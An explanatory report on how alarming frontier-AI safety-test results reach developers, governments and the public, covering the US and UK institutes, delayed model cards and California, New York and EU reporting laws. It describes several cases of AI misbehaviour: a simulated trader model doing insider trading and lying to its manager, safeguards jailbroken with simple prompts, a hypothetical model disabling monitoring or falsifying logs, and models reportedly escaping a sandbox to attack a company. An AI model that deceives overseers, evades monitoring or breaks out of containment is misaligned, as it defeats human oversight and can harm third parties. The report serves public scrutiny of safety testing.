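# Who reports alarming safety-test results from frontier AI: developers, government institutes and outside evaluators

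## Who tests frontier AI models and who learns the results

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Moonshot AI test their own models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. A few government institutes and a small number of independent evaluators (non-government organisations such as METR and Apollo Research) also test them. When a result is alarming, several of these parties may know well before the public does, and it is often unclear which of them has to tell the public, which are allowed to, and which can hold the result back.

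The first arrangements for testing frontier models and sharing the results were voluntary. In 2023 and 2024, developers made promises to governments, and Britain and the United States set up institutes that test models with the developers' consent. California, New York and the European Union have since added binding duties, but the two institutes still need developers' consent to get access to models.

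### What a test can turn up

An adverse finding is a test result that shows a dangerous ability, a failed safeguard or harmful behaviour by a model. An incident is an event in which a model affects real people or systems. Different people need to hear about each.

The British government's testing body, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), supplied some early examples. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and its older documents carry that name. The AI Safety Institute (2024) compared models' answers to 101 microbiology questions and found that accuracy had risen from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. This is a rough measure of ability, since knowing microbiology is very different from misusing it. Testers therefore also run uplift studies, which measure whether people get further on a harmful task with the model than with only a web search.

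The institute also worked with Faculty AI on safeguards, the trained refusals and filters that keep users away from such abilities. Basic prompting got past one model's safeguards immediately. More sophisticated attacks took a couple of hours, and fairly unskilled people could carry them out.

A developer can sometimes repair a flawed safeguard in days, and publishing the flaw before then helps attackers, so there is a decent case for a short delay in publication with a set end date. The case is weaker for findings about a model's abilities, because the developer can restrict them or withhold the model but cannot easily remove them, so there may be no fix to wait for.

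Harmful behaviour is a separate category because a model can engage in it without being asked. For the British government's AI summit in November 2023, Apollo Research gave a model a simulated job as a stock trader and told it that insider trading was illegal. The test put the fictional firm under financial pressure and had a simulated colleague pass on a merger tip. The model traded on the tip 70% of the time and frequently lied about it to its simulated manager. This was an adverse finding because the trades were simulated and nobody lost money. If the model had made the same trades through a real brokerage, it would have been an incident, and the people on the other side of the trades would have had a claim to know.

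The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting in its slides for a May 2026 workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). NIST describes information sharing as a continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, and incident reporting as a formal notice to a designated government body. A worrying test result with no effect outside the laboratory would usually fall under information sharing, the looser arrangement.

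### Who runs the tests, and whom they can tell

Developers run most of the tests and write up the results themselves, usually in a system card, a document that also covers the model's abilities and risks. The British government gave this as a reason for building its own institute. Its founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), noted that most testing of advanced models happened inside the leading companies and that no one outside them, including governments, could verify the results.

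Government testers have several advantages over outside evaluators. They can draw on secret knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks. They also have more money. Christina Knight, a former adviser at the US institute, pointed out in an interview that many independent researchers cannot afford the computing power for thorough tests (Frazier, Knight and Patja, 2025, *Christina Knight on AI Safety Institutes and Testing Frontier AI Models*). Developers also often lend the US institute versions of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can measure what the model can do separately from what it will refuse to do.

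Independent evaluators have fewer resources and depend on the access developers grant them, but they have been involved from the start. METR and Apollo Research both supplied demonstrations for the 2023 summit.

Whoever runs the test, the result can reach four audiences:

- The developer, which needs it to fix the model or reconsider the release.
- A government, in confidence, so that it can prepare defences or decide whether to act.
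- Affected third parties, meaning people whose software, service or data the finding concerns, such as the volunteers who maintain a program in which a model has found a security hole.
- The public, which includes customers, legislators and the researchers who might check the claim.

Security researchers who find software flaws customarily follow coordinated disclosure, telling those who can fix a flaw first and the public later. AI testing began without an equally settled custom. The British founding paper promised to share findings "appropriately" with policymakers, regulators, private companies, international partners and the public. That list covers nearly everyone, and "appropriately" leaves open who would actually be told.

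### The British and American institutes

Rishi Sunak's government launched UK AISI on 2 November 2023. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the launch put an existing team, the Frontier AI Taskforce, on a permanent footing, and leading AI companies agreed to work with the institute. The institute was part of a government department and had no statutory basis. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote that it was not a regulator, would share information "on a voluntary basis" and would take no responsibility for release decisions. It could tell a developer that a model was dangerous but could not license or block it.

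The AI Security Institute's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* mentioned government plans to give the institute a statutory footing, partly so that developers would know how they were supposed to work with it. In July 2026, the UK government broke up its science department and moved responsibility for the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister (*Machinery of Government changes*).

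The American institute began much as the British one did, but its history has been less stable. President Joe Biden issued an executive order on AI in late 2023, his commerce secretary announced a US AI Safety Institute within days, and it began work inside NIST in early 2024. Knight described both institutes as scientific offices without regulatory powers. Of the ten or so such bodies worldwide in mid-2025, she counted only the European Union's AI Office as a regulator.

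On 3 June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had been justified in the name of national security, and made the centre the AI industry's main point of contact in government. CAISI was still to test models, signing voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Its mandate gave it no power to license or stop a model.

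In autumn 2026 the centre changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with President Trump's preferred term for AI. The mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the 2025 text almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre's annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of UK AISI's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

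### What the access agreements are known to contain

The first American agreements date from August 2024, when NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced separate memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI. Each gave the institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute planned to work with its British partners and send both companies suggestions for safety improvements. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the memoranda as not legally binding.

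In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and renegotiated its older ones. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST did not list the evaluations. The new agreements also allow testing in classified settings, whereas the 2025 mandate referred to unclassified evaluations. That may be sensible for weapons-related work, but it means the public initially can't see the results. Staff from other agencies can also take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health among its members. Results shared with the government in confidence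 can therefore reach many people across several agencies.

Both announcements describe the agreements without reproducing them, and neither covers publication. Readers cannot tell from them whether CAISI may publish an adverse finding over a developer's objection, how long the developer may review a draft, who decides what counts as a trade secret, or what would stop a developer from withdrawing access after an unwelcome report. The last gap seems the most important, because an institute that needs a developer's permission to test has a reason to avoid displeasing it, even if nobody ever threatens to withdraw access. The practice of announcing arrangements but keeping their terms private has continued. On 3 August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary testing framework but did not release the document, the metrics or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing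 framework, keeps details under wraps*).

UK AISI has been more open about its general policy. In February 2024 it said it planned to publish "a select portion of our evaluation results", leaving out proprietary, sensitive or national-security information. The exclusions for proprietary and national-security information protect the developer and the state respectively, but "sensitive" could cover almost anything. The institute did not explain who decides what to withhold when it and a developer disagree.

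It also keeps its methods confidential so that nobody can game the tests. As Knight explained, once the answers to a test leak, they can end up in a new model's training data, and the model then scores well without being any better or safer. That is a good reason to hide the questions, but a tester can usually do so and still publish the score, the model's name and the date.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

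Before either institute existed, the Biden White House obtained voluntary commitments from leading AI companies. Seven signed in July 2023, and FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* put the total at 16 by August 2024. The companies promised to have their models tested before release by their own staff and by outsiders, to share information about risks with governments and one another, and to publish a report with each significant new model. Those reports were to include results on dangerous abilities, except where the company judged it irresponsible to disclose them. The commitments set no deadline or penalty.

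The next set came from a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where the British government helped secure pledges from 16 companies to identify, assess and manage the risks of their models. The Seoul text was more explicit about who should receive information. Companies were to be open with the public unless doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society, and to share more detailed information with trusted parties such as their home governments. A developer could therefore withhold a bad result from the public and still honour the commitment by telling a government.

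In April 2024 UK AISI signed an agreement with its American counterpart to test models jointly and share access to them. In May it released its first test results, which it said covered four language models from major companies. It did not name them, so readers learned that some popular models had weak safeguards but not which ones.

That agreement led to two public reports on named models, one in November 2024 on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one in December on OpenAI's o1. NIST presented both as joint pre-deployment tests. According to the Claude report, testers from both countries got past the safeguards on the version they tested, which Anthropic had supplied voluntarily. The American testers did so in most cases with publicly known techniques.

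The institutes tested the models before release but published their reports afterward, about four weeks after Anthropic released its model and about two weeks after OpenAI released o1. The developers saw the findings before the public did. The two reports set an example others could follow, but no rule required the institutes to publish a third. That November, UK AISI, which had evaluated 16 models in its first year, wrote that it could not release all its results because they often contained sensitive material.

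### One invented finding, from the test to a public page

The following case is made up, but each step in it is one that real arrangements allow.

A hypothetical developer, Northgate, plans to launch a model in three weeks and gives a government institute temporary access to test it. Northgate has already shaped the result by choosing which version the institute tests, how long it has access and whether the safeguards are on. Northgate could also have refused access, and the institute would then have had no results to report.

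On day 4 a tester sees the model write a working attack on a popular backup program. The safeguard that should refuse such requests fails about one time in five. One tester's log isn't enough to establish a finding, so the team repeats the test. This takes several days, and the team leader may decide that the evidence is too thin to write up. Sometimes that will be the right decision, but nobody outside will know it was made.

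On day 9 the institute reports the failure rate to Northgate. Northgate's engineers dispute it, adjust a filter and ask for a retest, in which the safeguard fails one time in 200. Both figures are accurate, but a page that includes only the later one makes the model look much safer and omits how close the earlier version came to release.

Other parts of government read the result on day 12. A security agency may want the attack technique for its own defensive work or worry about copycats, and it can ask for the result to be classified. If it succeeds, the public version might not be released.

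The volunteers who maintain the backup program don't yet know about the flaw, and the institute and Northgate could each assume the other has told them. Once the volunteers hear, they need time to write a fix and get it to users. This delay is the best justified in the story, and it ends on a definite date, but it applies only to the details of the flaw. There is no need to wait for the fix before reporting that the model can find and exploit such flaws.

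Northgate launches on day 21 and publishes its system card. In the card, the company covers the matter in one sentence, writing that outside testers identified a weakness in the safeguards and that it has addressed the weakness. The sentence is accurate, but it omits the ability and both failure rates.

The institute sends its draft report to Northgate, which asks for redactions of passages it considers proprietary. Lawyers then read the draft, followed by a senior official or a minister, who can postpone it or refuse to publish. A superior can also end publication altogether, as happened at CAISI in June 2026. If an independent evaluator had run the test, its contract with Northgate would have determined whether and when it could publish. In this case the official agrees, and the report goes online eight weeks after the test, when the model has been on sale for more than a month.

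## Late and missing safety reports: Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 in 2025

In 2025 Google and xAI each released a leading model without a system card, unlike Northgate in the invented case, which published one on launch day. There is no sign that either company hid an alarming result, but for weeks nobody outside the companies could check whether there was one.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model that anyone could use for free. The company said it beat rivals on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins" but published nothing about safety tests. PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* contains a timeline of what followed, and TIME added several details that August.

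| Date in 2025 | Days after release | What Google disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 0 | No safety information |
| 16 April | 22 | A short model card with a brief section on safety tests and no mention of outside testers |
| 28 April | 34 | A 17-page version with specific test results and a mention of unnamed outside testers |
| 27 June | 94 | The last update to the card; a longer technical report also appeared in late June |
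| 29 August | 157 | A statement to TIME that named three outside testers and UK AISI |

On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the model had no card because it was an experimental release. She said Google had already run safety tests and would publish the results when the model went into full production. This is a weak excuse, because if the tests were finished, Google had results it could have published. The release was also large, since Google had offered the model to all its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions, a few days earlier.

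Google told Nolan and Kahn (2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*) that a report was "forthcoming", but did not answer their questions about whether UK AISI had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the first model card came out, AI governance expert Kevin Bankston called it "meager" and "worrisome". Google told Fortune it was "inaccurate" to suggest that it had gone back on its commitments.

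The fuller model card of 28 April described "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. This fairly reassuring result makes the delay look more like a low priority than a cover-up, though readers in early April had no way to tell which it was.

### The parliamentarians' letter and Google's reply

On 29 August PauseAI published an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians, including the former defence secretary Des Browne, accused Google of breaking promises it made at the Seoul summit. PauseAI's case rested on two of those promises. The first was to assess a model's risks before deploying it. PauseAI alleged only a breach of the spirit of this promise, since Google said it had tested the model before release. The complaint was much stronger on the second promise, which was to explain how outsiders such as governments take part in testing. Reporters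 had asked Google about this in April and got no answer.

The signatories wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it and to publish safety reports on a set timetable. They also asked Google to name every government agency and outside tester involved and give the dates of their tests (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models undergo safety checks "as part of our development process", "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". It told TIME that the outside testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, but acknowledged that UK AISI had received the model only after its release on 25 March. The institute therefore had no chance to warn Google about this model before the public was using it, although the phrase "development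 process" suggests earlier testing. Google could argue that the experimental version didn't count as deployment, a loophole the signatories wanted to close.

Other developers had also interpreted their promises loosely. OpenAI launched its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and published the safety report 22 days later, the same delay as for Google's first card. It published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying the model was "not a frontier model". Under a voluntary promise, the developer decides what counts as deployment and which models are important enough to report on. PauseAI's British director, Joseph Miller, told TIME that the group had singled out Google mainly because DeepMind is based in London.

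### Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, also without a system card. The company said it had run internal evaluations but gave no details, Fortune (2025) reported. Researchers at competing developers objected in public. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the launch "reckless", and Boaz Barak of OpenAI pointed out that other developers customarily publish such cards, according to Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*. Both men worked for xAI's competitors, and OpenAI had been late with a report of its own that year. They were still right about the facts.

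xAI's eventual card is harder to date than Google's. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), from November, links to a Grok 4 card whose file name carries the date 20 August, six weeks after launch. Yet TIME wrote on 29 August that xAI had still not released any safety report for the model. Either the card went online later than its file name suggests or TIME missed it. A developer that wants people to read its safety results can easily avoid this kind of confusion by announcing them.

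The card was xAI's first, and the company published it with a risk management framework, its policy for handling severe risks. A LessWrong forum post, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, argued that the framework would do very little to reduce risk. xAI then released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1. Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* reported, based on company documents, that the release violated the new policy.

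### What the government institutes could have said

The public learned about UK AISI's work on Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google. Neither TIME nor Fortune included a statement from the institute in its report on the letter. The coverage of Grok 4 mentions no government test. CAISI may have had nothing to report on either model, because in 2025 its only announced testing agreements were with OpenAI and Anthropic.

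UK AISI probably could have said more about Gemini 2.5 Pro, as it had about Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The terms of its access to Google's models are private and may have included a confidentiality clause, so it's hard to know how much it was free to say. But it could have asked every developer to agree to a public list of the models it had received and when it received them. Such a list would reveal no test questions, weaknesses or trade secrets. In April 2025 it would have shown whether UK AISI had received Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google didn't make clear until late August.

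The main objection is that a list would also expose the developers that had handed over nothing, and some might then refuse to cooperate. But customers and legislators would want to know if a developer was missing from the list. If the institute had not seen Grok 4 before launch, saying so would have given the public more information than xAI did.

### Who designs the tests and decides what to publish

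A card published on time can still leave out a lot. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, regularly has a panel of outside experts grade the main developers. Its *AI Safety Index* (2025), published on 17 July, found that only three of the seven companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) reported substantive tests for abilities that could help with large-scale harm such as biological or cyber terrorism. The panel had finished scoring before Grok 4's release. One reviewer complained that even these three companies seldom explained how a given test related to the risk. The reviewer had "very low confidence" that companies were detecting dangerous abilities in time.

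The latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and evidence up to 3 June 2026. It concludes that almost no company obtains genuinely independent review of its safety tests. Google DeepMind and OpenAI offer to pay outside testers, and other companies disclose little about whether their testers are free to publish.

Developers therefore largely control both the design of dangerous-capability tests and the disclosure of the results. A low score on a hacking test may mean that the model is bad at hacking, or that the testers gave it poor tools and too few attempts. Even if the developer reports the score honestly, readers who can't inspect the test won't know which explanation is right.

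For risk assessment, the 2026 panel gave Google DeepMind a C+ based on Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI a D- based on Grok 4.1. For each danger it tested, Google stated whether the model reached a level that its framework treats as critical. In hacking, Gemini passed an earlier alert threshold but stayed below the critical level. xAI published scores for biology, hacking and deception without assigning a level of risk, and had no results on whether the model could automate AI research. One reviewer called such omissions "gaping holes". To its credit, xAI did disclose that deception and manipulation had both increased in Grok 4.1.

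The grades rest on public documents and a company survey that xAI did not return, so a developer that tests thoroughly in private would still score badly. That is reasonable in a measure of disclosure but would be unfair in a measure of safety. The panel graded Grok 4.1 even though xAI had since published the *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), which mentions that unnamed outside evaluators tested an early version of that model for refusals.

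### Why results before and after safeguards both matter

The 2025 Index asked Google to publish results for its models without safeguards. In March 2025, four researchers at FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, had argued in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) that developers should test each model before and after adding safeguards. The first test measures what the model could do if someone tricked it, retrained it or stole it, and the second measures whether the safeguards hold. With only one of these results, a reader can't tell whether a model lacks the knowledge to answer or is refusing to.

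The group's article *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025) illustrates this with four models. The researchers could not access versions without safeguards, so they estimated the models' ability with multiple-choice questions about hazardous chemistry that were mild enough not to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

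| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | under 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 look equally worrying if judged only by what they knew. Refusals alone make o1 look about as safe as Gemini 1.5 Pro, but o1 knew much more chemistry, so its safety depended far more on its safeguards. GPT-4o was the only model to exceed both of the researchers' thresholds, 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance. The researchers chose those numbers purely for illustration, and making a weapon takes far more than answering chemistry questions. The study is good evidence that knowledge and compliance don't always rise together, but much weaker evidence of how dangerous any of the four models was.

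Company reports at the time rarely allowed this comparison. OpenAI gave results from both before and after safeguards for o1, but Anthropic gave only results from before them for Claude 3.5, and Google only results from after them for Gemini 1.5. The researchers found no reported safety evaluation for R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, even though Barak had included DeepSeek among the developers that usually publish cards.

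Bowen and colleagues wanted the law to require developers to give both sets of results to approved government bodies. The public would learn at least whether a model had crossed a danger threshold set in advance. The researchers also wanted government institutes to have access to models without safeguards so that developers' figures could be checked. This division seems sensible because a threshold result warns the public without giving attackers useful information.

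### How Google and xAI report in 2026

Google's reports have become more detailed. In November 2025 it published a model card for Gemini 3 Pro and a separate safety report, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Google did not name the outside institutions that had tested the model. In February 2026 it published a new card for Gemini 3.1 Pro but referred readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report for more detail about the tests.

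It is less clear whether Google now publishes its model cards on time. In late November 2026, Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page listed a card for Gemini 4 Argon, last updated on 13 October. It listed none for Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google had opened to selected users on 28 October, or for Gemini 4 Neon, which it had released on 18 November. Google may have published those cards elsewhere. The page also gives only the date of each card's latest update, which is 27 June 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it doesn't show that the model went 22 days without a card.

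xAI, which now trades as SpaceXAI, promises a detailed card for every frontier model. It launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and the newsletter *Model Drop* noted that there was no card. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) carries the date 14 July. Six days is a big improvement on six weeks, but California law by then required large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments no later than release. xAI may have met that duty with another document. It has since issued a longer version of the card, and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* runs to about 40 pages.

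The Grok 4.5 card comes close to what Bowen and colleagues asked for, at least on hacking. With its safeguards off, the model scored 80.4% on a test of reproducing and exploiting known software flaws. xAI reports refusals separately: under attack, the finished model complied with 0.73% of the prompts it should have refused. The biology and chemistry results are less useful because xAI calls the model's knowledge of these subjects "sub-threshold" but gives no figure for the threshold alongside the scores. The model scored 87.3% on the same chemistry test that the FAR.AI group used.

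xAI also added results on AI research, which the Index had found missing. It treats a high score there mainly as a selling point, in keeping with the card's stated aim of showing where the model is "most useful". The hacking comparison has a related flaw. Next to Grok's 80.4%, xAI lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at 0.0%, and a footnote explains that Claude refused the tasks. The chart thus compares one model's ability without safeguards to another's behaviour with them, and a reader who skips the footnote would conclude that Claude can't hack at all.

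## What reporting laws require in California, New York and the European Union

When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI released Grok 4, no law required either company to publish a system card with its model. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required something similar since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025 and relies more on confidential reports to a regulator.

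All three laws give developers only days to report an incident. But they define an incident mostly by the harm it does, so an alarming test result that harmed no one reaches the authorities more slowly, if at all.

### Who has to report, and what silence can cost

*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) and *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) share most of their definitions. Under both, a frontier model is a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains one, or starts to, is a frontier developer. Most of the duties fall only on large developers, which are those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

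These thresholds are easy to apply, but they measure size rather than danger. A model trained more efficiently could be just as capable and still fall below them. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that.

The EU law covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk". It presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, and the European Commission can add other models. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents. The Act gives little detail on how to do this, so the Commission released a more detailed Code of Practice in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as voluntary. A developer that doesn't sign it must show in some other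 way that it complies with the Act.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025 for new models |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe it happened | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
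| Deadline if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The Commission could not enforce the EU rules until 2 August 2026, and developers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

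The American penalties are small compared with the EU's. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $300 million in the EU and $1 million per violation in California. New York's legislators originally wanted bigger fines, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Both state laws require every frontier developer to report incidents, but they penalize only large developers for failing to do so.

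### What developers must publish

California and New York require large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks, what results would worry them and what they would do in response. The laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

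Developers must also publish a transparency report on or before the day they release a new model, and a system card can serve as the report. A large developer's report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved.

SB 53 would have caused trouble for Google in March 2025, because it makes no exception for "experimental" releases such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. It exempts a developer only if the main purpose of giving outsiders the model is to develop or evaluate it, which is hard to argue about a free product with a huge audience. But the law would not have made Google name its outside testers. It requires developers to disclose "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", and a sentence or two might be enough.

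Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This improves on a system card that leaves out a bad result without any sign of the omission. Both states also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

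The EU rules give the public less information. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories of the Code publish summaries of their frameworks and risk reports only when this is needed to reduce risks, and some "similarly safe or safer" models are exempt. This wording leaves developers plenty of room to decide that a summary isn't needed.

### What only the authorities see

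The EU makes up for this by requiring private disclosures. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires signatories to give the AI Office their full, unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it. Before they put a model on the European market, they must also submit a Safety and Security Model Report, which covers the risks they found and what they did about them. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch AI policy organisation, counts this among the Code's most notable commitments. It is the strongest pre-release duty in the three laws, since neither American state receives a full risk assessment before launch.

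California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their *internal* use of frontier models. Internal use matters because a company can use a powerful model for months before releasing it, or never release it. Summaries are due every three months by default, but a developer may choose another "reasonable schedule" by telling the office in writing. New York's office has to agree to a different schedule.

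Incident reports and these summaries are both exempt from public-records requests. California's legislature reasoned that releasing them might threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. That's a fair reason to withhold some details, but the exemption covers the whole document, including the developer's name and the date.

California's law explicitly lets officials send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, federal agencies and other state agencies. It gives no such permission for the summaries about internal use, and it orders the office to restrict them to staff who need to know. New York's office can share both. In the legal analysis *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) find restrictions like California's confusing, because information about unreleased models may be what federal security officials most need.

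Californians will get some information from an annual report that the Office of Emergency Services must send to the legislature and the governor, starting on 1 January 2027. The report must anonymise and aggregate information about the incidents the office has reviewed, and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, developers' cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It could reveal a useful trend if many developers report incidents, but if only one or two do, it will be hard to say anything specific without identifying them. The report doesn't have to cover the summaries of internal risk.

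New York's first annual report is due a year later, in 2028, and may be more informative because it can include not only anonymised incidents but any information the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. The office can also write rules that require more reporting or publication, for instance about what happened after an incident. California's office has no comparable power under SB 53.

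### Does a bad test result count as an incident?

Both states require developers to report a "critical safety incident", and they define it in the same way. So does Illinois, which has enacted a similar law. Four kinds of event qualify:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
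- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the clause on deception can apply when nobody has come to harm, so it is the only clause that can cover adverse findings. It applies only to deception that happens "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

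To test whether a model will switch off its own monitoring, testers might give it a reason to do so and a way to do it. If the model switches off the monitoring and lies about it, the developer has nothing to report, because the test was designed to bring out that behaviour. But the exclusion shouldn't apply if the model unexpectedly falsifies its activity logs during a programming test to hide its cheating from the monitoring system, because that test was designed to measure programming.

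KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reads the exclusion more broadly. Its article *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of hacking evaluation in which OpenAI's models attacked another company in July 2026. Arnold and Llerena disagree because, in their view, OpenAI was using the evaluation to measure hacking skill in a closed environment and had not designed it to elicit an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the text better, because the legislature could have left out the words "designed to elicit this behavior" if it had wanted to exclude all evaluations.

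Some exclusion for tests designed to elicit deception makes sense, because developers should be looking for deception and might run fewer of these tests if they had to report every case they found. But oddly, a company may have to tell the state within 15 days about deception it discovers by accident, yet can keep quiet about deception it demonstrates in a well-run experiment.

A finding that isn't excluded must still meet the clause's other conditions. The model must have deceived its developer, so a lie to a user or an outside tester isn't enough. Apollo Research's simulated trader, which lied to its simulated manager about insider trading, wouldn't count. The deception must also have been aimed at the developer's controls or monitoring. Finally, it must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest condition to satisfy. They point out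 that the developer may need a full investigation to find out whether the risk has increased, but one purpose of a report is to start that investigation.

California officials have interpreted SB 53's reporting requirement narrowly. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August 2026 that the law had not required OpenAI to report the July hack because it fell below the reporting threshold, according to the local news site Mission Local. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report broadly favourable to SB 53, lists getting the government enough information on serious incidents among the issues California still has to resolve.

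The EU's definition of a serious incident requires much less harm but has no clause on deception. As the compliance company Standard Intelligence summarises it, a serious incident is one that directly or indirectly causes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. One serious injury is enough, even if the model caused it only indirectly. In California, a single injury counts only if it follows from a loss of control or tampering with a model's weights.

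A result confined to a laboratory doesn't meet the EU definition of a serious incident either. The Code requires developers to consider "near misses" when they assess risks or review their frameworks, but it doesn't treat them as serious incidents. It gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a guide by the law firm BCLP. That rule might apply if a model breaks into another company's systems during a test, though this is less clear if the model isn't on the European market yet.

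When an incident does qualify, the EU also asks for much more detail. A Californian report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. Signatories of the EU Code must describe the chain of events, the harm, the model's role and the root cause. According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary of the Code, they must then send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the law firm network act legal cautions that this may not hold in practice.

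### A biological weapons result under all three laws

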